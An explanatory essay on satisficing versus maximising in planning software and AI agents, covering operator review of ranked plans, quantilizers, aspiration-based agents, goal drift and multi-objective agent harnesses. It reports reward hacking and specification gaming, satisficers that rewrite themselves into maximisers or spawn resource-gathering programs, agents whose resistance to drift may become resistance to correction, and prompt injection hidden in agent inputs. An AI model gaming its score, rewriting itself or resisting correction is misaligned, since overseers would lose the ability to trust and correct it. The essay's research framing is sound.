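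A long list of options can also give a false sense of choice, as with the near-identical routes in Kewley and colleagues' Army test. The 6,000 solutions in the second DASH amount to about 300 per problem, but that number doesn't show how many were substantially different. Suppose the lorry's planner displays A and nine versions of it, each with one street changed and a risk between 78 and 80. The operator can study all ten carefully and still do no better than a risk of 78, because the planner doesn't display D, which has a risk of 10.

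Even a varied list of plans may leave out something important. Howard and colleagues had sliders for doses to organs and tumour areas but none for the machine's output, and the plans they chose needed about 14% more of it. If the lorry's operator sees only time and total risk, they can't tell that D could put much of its risk on a few thousand people beside the bypass. In battle planning, a single figure for the chance of success can hide a guess about what the enemy will do. CSET notes that no software can remove that uncertainty.

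People may be least able to check a plan where the software adds most, because an operator who would never have thought of an option may not know what could go wrong with it. One sergeant in the second DASH told DefenseScoop that it had made him think of satellites where he would normally have sent an aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

Time limits make all of this worse. Someone who tried to review all 6,000 solutions in the hour it took to produce them would have 0.6 seconds for each. Even ten can be too many. If checking a course of action properly takes two minutes, checking ten takes 20, longer than people in the second DASH needed to write three of their own. In practice, an operator will look at the first few plans on the list, so whoever designs the ranking largely determines which plan is chosen.

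### Making the choice count

Designers can give people a real choice by showing fewer plans that differ more. For the lorry, showing B, C and D would be more useful than showing B and two near copies of it. The plans should differ in ways that matter to the people involved, such as the route or the type of weapon. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support.

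An explanation that contrasts two plans helps more than a list of one plan's merits. For example, the display could show that D takes 30 minutes longer than B but prevents 40 expected deaths per million journeys. It could also show that the planner ranks B above D only if saving a minute is worth more than 4/3 expected deaths per million journeys. The operator can dispute that figure more easily than a score of 130. In the cloud example, a note that the infrared weapon ranked first only because the planner assumed clear skies would have made the mistake easy to see.

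Explanations can also mislead. Some programs in the second DASH experiment gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that this made battle managers more confident. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Calculating the contrast between plans directly from the planner's figures is safer than having a language model write a persuasive explanation afterwards. This proposal is sensible but has little evidence behind it, because the experiments' reported results do not show whether such contrasts help operators reject bad plans.

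Training has to cover how the software fails as well as how to use it. Henley praised the programs in the first DASH for needing very little training, but software that is easy to use isn't necessarily easy to check. CSET recommends that operators study a program's limits and that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam. It also recommends regular certification for units and a record of software faults and user mistakes. Such a record would help show how often people catch errors, which the published DASH results don't show. Training sessions could include planted faults so that operators don't get used to approving everything.

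The time for review should depend on whether anyone can undo the action. If the lorry's operator approves B and notices D the next day, later lorries can take D. A course of radiotherapy in 30 sessions gives staff some chance to correct a plan after the first session. Radiosurgery usually delivers the whole dose in one session, and nobody can recall a bomb after it is dropped. In the last two cases, a second person should check the plan before anyone carries it out.

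A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each misses 40% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 16% of faults get past both. If both trust the same ranking and overlook the same faults, 40% still get past them. The second reviewer could assess the situation before seeing the software's recommendation, or check the plan against data the software did not use, such as a weather report.

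Waiting can also get people killed, for instance when a missile is already on its way. Commanders can reduce this conflict between speed and checking by separating the steps they can reverse from those they can't. They might move and refuel aircraft based on a plan that software produced in eight seconds, then check the planned strike while the aircraft are in the air. CSET suggests that commanders decide in advance when and where staff may use such software, which would let them make at least part of the judgement without time pressure.

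## Whether AI agents should be built to accept good enough

The planners described so far accept a good-enough plan because they run out of time. Some researchers want AI agents, programs that choose and carry out many actions by themselves, to accept a good-enough plan even when they have time to find a better one. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough to put it into a program. A powerful agent that maximised welfare under an imperfect definition could do great harm, so Heitzig concludes that designers should try to prevent powerful agents from maximising anything.

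### When a high score stops meaning a good result

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program maximised its score by circling tightly to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how this happens. A language model can give three answers to a question. The measured score is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature that answer 3 has a lot of.

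| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | **0.64** |

A program that looks for the highest score picks answer 3, which is the worst. Anyone who checked the score only on ordinary answers would probably still trust it, because answer 1 beats answer 2 on both measures and answer 3 rarely appears.

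Searching through more answers can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a program draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.51 with 75. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern, as well as cases where the true value keeps rising as the search intensifies, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

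*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a program that chose among candidate actions for a robot by their predicted safety and task scores. The more candidates it compared, the more it favoured those with over-optimistic predictions. Similarly, if a planner compares thousands of routes by estimated risk, the route with the lowest estimate is more likely than most to be one whose risk the planner has underestimated.

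### Accepting anything above a threshold

In the example, a plain satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 would accept answer 1 or answer 3. If the program takes the first acceptable answer the model gives, it gets answer 1 about 96% of the time, and average acceptability is 0.88. If it works down from the highest score, it gets answer 3 every time. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the safety comes from looking at ordinary answers first.

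A threshold on an average also allows wild gambles. Suppose an agent must choose a plan that produces at least nine paperclips on average. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none, averages ten and meets the threshold.

The designers could instead count at most nine paperclips in each outcome before taking the average, which rules out the gamble. But an agent that maximises this capped score still has a reason to go to extremes, because it can always try to become slightly more certain that it has nine. It might count them over and over, or remove anyone who could take one away. Heitzig proposes asking for a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to pursue the last fraction of a per cent.

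### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself can easily meet any threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. If the original task is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier than doing the task.

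A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example in which only a maximiser meets the threshold. An agent that wants an average of nine paperclips enters a game show with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it gets ten if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine because nine is enough, so its average before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse and average nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser before the toss.

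An agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, because it could plan to refuse the nine. But it would then behave exactly as a maximiser does. With a threshold of eight, the agent would have no reason to change, so the danger is greatest when the threshold is hard to reach.

A satisficer could also build a separate program to gather resources for it, without modifying itself. That program might keep running after the satisficer had enough resources.

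How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. An agent that writes and runs software can rewrite itself or build things even if its target is modest, while a route planner that only outputs a list of roads can't do either.

### Drawing from the best part of a trusted range

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score and draws at random from the best fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%.

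For the three answers above, the trusted range is the model's ordinary output.

| Fraction q | Chance of answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | **0.88** |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate q improves on the model's ordinary output, while a very small q gives the same answer as a maximiser.

Quantilizers come with a guarantee that a plain satisficer lacks. If an action a has probability D(a) in the trusted range, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which is never negative. Then

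expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted range

If the trusted range has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. This limit holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other method with the same cap on harm achieves a higher expected score.

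The guarantee also partly addresses Armstrong's concern. If people hand a task over to a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000. But if the trusted range comes from engineers who build optimising software every day, handing over the task is ordinary behaviour and the cap offers little protection.

### How good is a tenfold cap?

In dangerous work, a tenfold increase in harm may be unacceptable. Suppose the lorry's trusted range is what experienced drivers do, which averages 50 expected deaths per million journeys. With q = 0.1, the cap is ten times that average, or 500 expected deaths per million journeys.

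The quantilizer can reach the cap. Suppose nine drivers in ten stop to check the valves, and all the leaks happen to the one who doesn't. If the score counts only time, the fastest tenth of journeys are the ones without a check. The quantilizer then never checks, and has ten times as many leaks as the drivers do on average.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately to ten decisions in a row, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the trusted range. An agent that draws a whole plan at once avoids this, but it can't re-rank its options after each step. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

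Carey found that the guarantee also fails if actions in the trusted range can do unlimited good that the score does not measure. A large benefit in the other nine tenths could then offset a large harm in the top tenth, making the average look fine, but the quantilizer would discard the benefit and keep the harm. Carey also showed that a common alternative, adding a reward for imitating people to the ordinary score, has no such guarantee and can allow unlimited losses.

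*MONA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy for gamed scores, points out that q and the trusted range are difficult to choose in practice. A designer who doesn't know how the score is wrong can't tell whether 0.5 or 0.02 is the right fraction. One approximation is to draw 100 plans from a model that imitates people and pick at random from the best ten. But a researcher commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

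Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score:

- A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
- A pinball program had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the score did not forbid this. The maximiser trapped the ball.

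The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. However, a program that imitated the human players did somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task. This was surprising because pinball was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from a limited number of human games and could only approximate a true quantilizer, which may explain part of the difference.

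These results support using human behaviour to limit how far an agent optimises a score that may be wrong. They give less support to quantilizing in particular, since plain imitation avoided the same traps and often performed better.

### Aiming for a region

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and a colleague (2024) give the agent a target region instead of a score to maximize. The region can cover several measures at once, and the method doesn't assume that more is better on any of them. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each.

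*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to the project, starts with the simplest case, in which the agent has to make the average of one quantity equal a target. An invented example with a dam shows how the agent passes a target from one step to the next. The dam's operator wants the total release over today and tomorrow to average 9 to 11 units of water. Rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, when the dam can release 4 to 8 units if it rains and 0 to 4 if it doesn't.

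1. The agent works backwards to find what is achievable. Tomorrow's release can average anything from 2 to 6 units, so releasing 6 today allows an average total of 8 to 12.
2. The middle of the target, 10, is halfway along that range. The agent therefore aims for the middle of tomorrow's range in each kind of weather, which is 6 units if it rains and 2 if it doesn't.
3. It keeps the target's width, which gives new targets of 5 to 7 units for rain and 1 to 3 for dry weather. If a target didn't fit within what is possible, the agent would shrink it.
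4. Tomorrow it sees the weather and follows the matching target. The new targets average 3 to 5 units, and adding today's 6 gives 9 to 11.

The agent can even start with an action that would overshoot. Suppose it has another reason to release 9 units today, which would make the average total at least 11. It can toss a coin to choose between releasing 9 and 3 units, and set later targets so that the overshoot and undershoot cancel out.

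With several measures, the ranges become regions. For time and risk, the agent finds three reference plans whose values are the corners of a triangle that overlaps the target region. It can reach any average inside the triangle by mixing the three plans.

Dima and colleagues proved that the average totals will fall in the target region if the agent has a correct model of its surroundings, the target is achievable, and the agent never returns to an earlier situation. The computing time for each step grows at a manageable rate as measures are added. They did not prove how long it takes to find the reference plans, but tests on random problems suggested that this time is manageable too.

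The guarantee covers averages, not individual outcomes. In the coin-toss version of the dam example, the two-day total could be as low as 6 or as high as 14, and 14 might cause a flood. The user can limit this risk by making the probability of an event one of the measures. A target for the lorry could require it to arrive by noon at least 90% of the time and to leak at most once in a million journeys.

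Many different actions usually lead to the same target region. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to prefer more cautious actions, such as those with less variable results, those close to what people normally do, or those that leave the agent less able to throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against completely minimising any of these measures, because that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid. They did not test whether the extra criteria make agents safer.

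A plain satisficer's target has no upper limit, so the maximum always qualifies, whereas a target region can exclude it. A quantilizer still ranks actions by a single score, but its guarantee covers harms that nobody listed, as long as actions in the trusted range seldom cause them. An aspiration-based agent's guarantee covers only the measures in its target, so an agent with a target only for water can meet it while doing unlimited damage to fish.

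Excluding very low values would be odd when the measure really is harm. If the lorry's target were a risk of 40 to 50 expected deaths per million journeys, the agent would avoid always using D, which has a risk of 10. A sensible target would set only an upper limit on risk, unless the operator suspected that very low estimates were errors.

### What stopping short costs

If the score is accurate, an agent that settles for less than the best plan wastes time, money or lives. Heitzig replies that the score is seldom accurate, and that the plan that scores highest on an imperfect measure tends to do poorly on what people really want. The pinball and hopping tests fit this view, but the lorry's time and fuel are easy to measure, and minimising them carries little risk once safety has its own limit.

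Satisficing programs sometimes learn faster than maximising ones. In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) tested a program that tries unfamiliar options only until one meets its target. Across 10,000 decisions on an artificial dataset and on sensor data from the space shuttle, it lost less reward than standard methods that aim for the maximum.

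However, the designers had to supply the target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) defines the ideal target for such programs as halfway between the best option and the second best. Only the best option can meet that target, so satisficing becomes the same as optimising. The programs' speed comes partly from the information the target gives about the options, so it is not good evidence that stopping short has no downside.

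Shinriki and colleagues also found that when the target is out of reach, the program never settles and keeps returning to options it has seldom tried. That is harmless in a simulation, but an agent controlling a chemical plant should not keep trying unfamiliar actions because someone set the target too high. Lowering the target based on experience reduced the losses. Dima and colleagues' method avoids the problem by first checking whether the target is achievable, though this works only if the model is right.

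Critics also doubt that maximising is the main danger. One commenter on Heitzig's agenda argued that any highly competent agent whose goals conflict with ours is dangerous, and that a world with a tenth of its matter turned into paperclips might be no better than one turned entirely into paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive the first but not the second, but agreed that giving up maximisation is only one of the steps needed. The agenda also includes preventing any agent, human or machine, from gaining too much power.

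Another commenter argued that any agent with consistent preferences is maximising something, whether or not its designers intended it. Heitzig accepts that one can always invent a score that makes a program's choices look optimal, for instance by giving 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. But a score invented afterwards did not cause the program to search for extreme plans, and the danger comes from that search. This argument seems right when designers know how their agent makes choices, but it is harder to apply to a trained neural network, because possibly nobody knows whether the network searches for a maximum.

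### Is one reward enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's goal should be a single number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising one reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to see, move and understand the people who use the kitchen. They also noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an aversion to risk.

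Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single-number reward can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals and machines. They argued that it would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour even if it could produce a capable agent. They prefer agents that keep a separate reward for each objective, which also makes it easier to change the agent's priorities later.

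The two papers partly answer different questions. The kitchen robot might become very capable and still throw away a child's drawing because it counts as mess. That would support Silver and colleagues on how intelligence can arise and Vamplew and colleagues on how to make it safe. Separate rewards make such a conflict visible, but they don't stop an agent from pursuing one of them to an extreme. An agent could also have separate rewards for cleanliness and speed but none for keeping the drawing.

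### Do language-model agents keep to their goals?

All of these designs need an agent that keeps the target it was given. An aspiration-based agent stores its target as numbers and updates it by a fixed rule. An agent built on a language model usually has its goal written at the start of a long text, followed by a growing record of everything it does.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested how well agents keep to a goal over more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, when different objectives require incompatible actions. All the agents tended to drift further from their goal when they had to adapt over a long period and when they were pressured to change course. As the record of earlier text grew, they also became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained.

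*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents do better. In its simulation, agents traded shares for a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift. A company that lets a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it could run into this problem.

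Both tests measured whether an agent sticks to an assigned goal while something pulls it towards another. They did not measure whether it can hold a set balance between two objectives, such as profit and a limit on losses. Sticking to a goal also isn't always safe. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, and supporters of satisficing want to avoid agents that pursue profit whatever happens.

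### Keeping safety separate when improving agents

Other researchers try to improve agents on several objectives at once. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) worked on agents that write software. They left the language model unchanged and improved its "harness", the instructions, tools and checks around it. A language model proposed changes to the harness, and the team measured how often the agent's code worked and how often it withstood a real attack.

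One paper compared several rules for deciding which changes to keep. Its own rule uses the weighted maximum, which favors changes that improve whichever objective is furthest behind.

| Rule for keeping a change | Code works | Code is secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Fixed limit on security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
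| Weighted maximum | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The fixed limit did little for security, for the same reason that a cap on risk lets the lorry's operator stop at B. This suggests that designers who want an agent to accept "good enough" should apply that standard to its performance before its safety.

These figures come from the 30 tasks the team used to improve the harness. On unfamiliar types of task, the harness's gain in security fell from 36.6 percentage points to 20.0. A rival method that combined both objectives into one score gained 20.0 points on the original tasks and nothing on the unfamiliar ones. Even a direct measure of security can therefore be misleading if a search optimizes too heavily for a few examples.

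*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent while it works on a single request. The agent attempts the task seven times, with changes to its instructions between attempts, and the program scores each attempt for success, quality of conduct and safety risk. The risk score measures how far untrusted information, such as text on a web page, influenced the agent. On 180 travel-planning requests, results varied greatly depending on which of the same seven attempts the program picked.

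| Language model | First attempt | Highest task score | Lowest risk | Balanced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.49 task, 0.53 risk | 0.67 task, 0.50 risk | 0.50 task, 0.13 risk | 0.59 task, 0.40 risk |
| Gemma | 0.75 task, 0.30 risk | 0.87 task, 0.25 risk | 0.65 task, 0.06 risk | 0.84 task, 0.21 risk |
| DeepSeek | 0.63 task, 0.28 risk | 0.75 task, 0.26 risk | 0.54 task, 0.02 risk | 0.73 task, 0.18 risk |

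With Gemma, picking the safest attempt instead of the most successful one cut the risk by about three-quarters and the task score by a quarter. The balanced choice reduced success only slightly, but most of the risk remained. Its rule rejects any attempt that is worse than the first attempt on success or safety, then ranks the rest by conduct first and safety second. A user who cares more about safety could put it first without running the search again.

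In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in the information that the agent read. They succeeded in 6 of 64 cases against the ordinary Qwen3 agent and in none against the improved one, which also completed more of its tasks. With only 64 attempts, the true success rate against the improved agent could still be as high as about 4.6%. The method also used about seven times as much computing as a single attempt at a travel plan, and it can only be as safe as the program that scores the risk.
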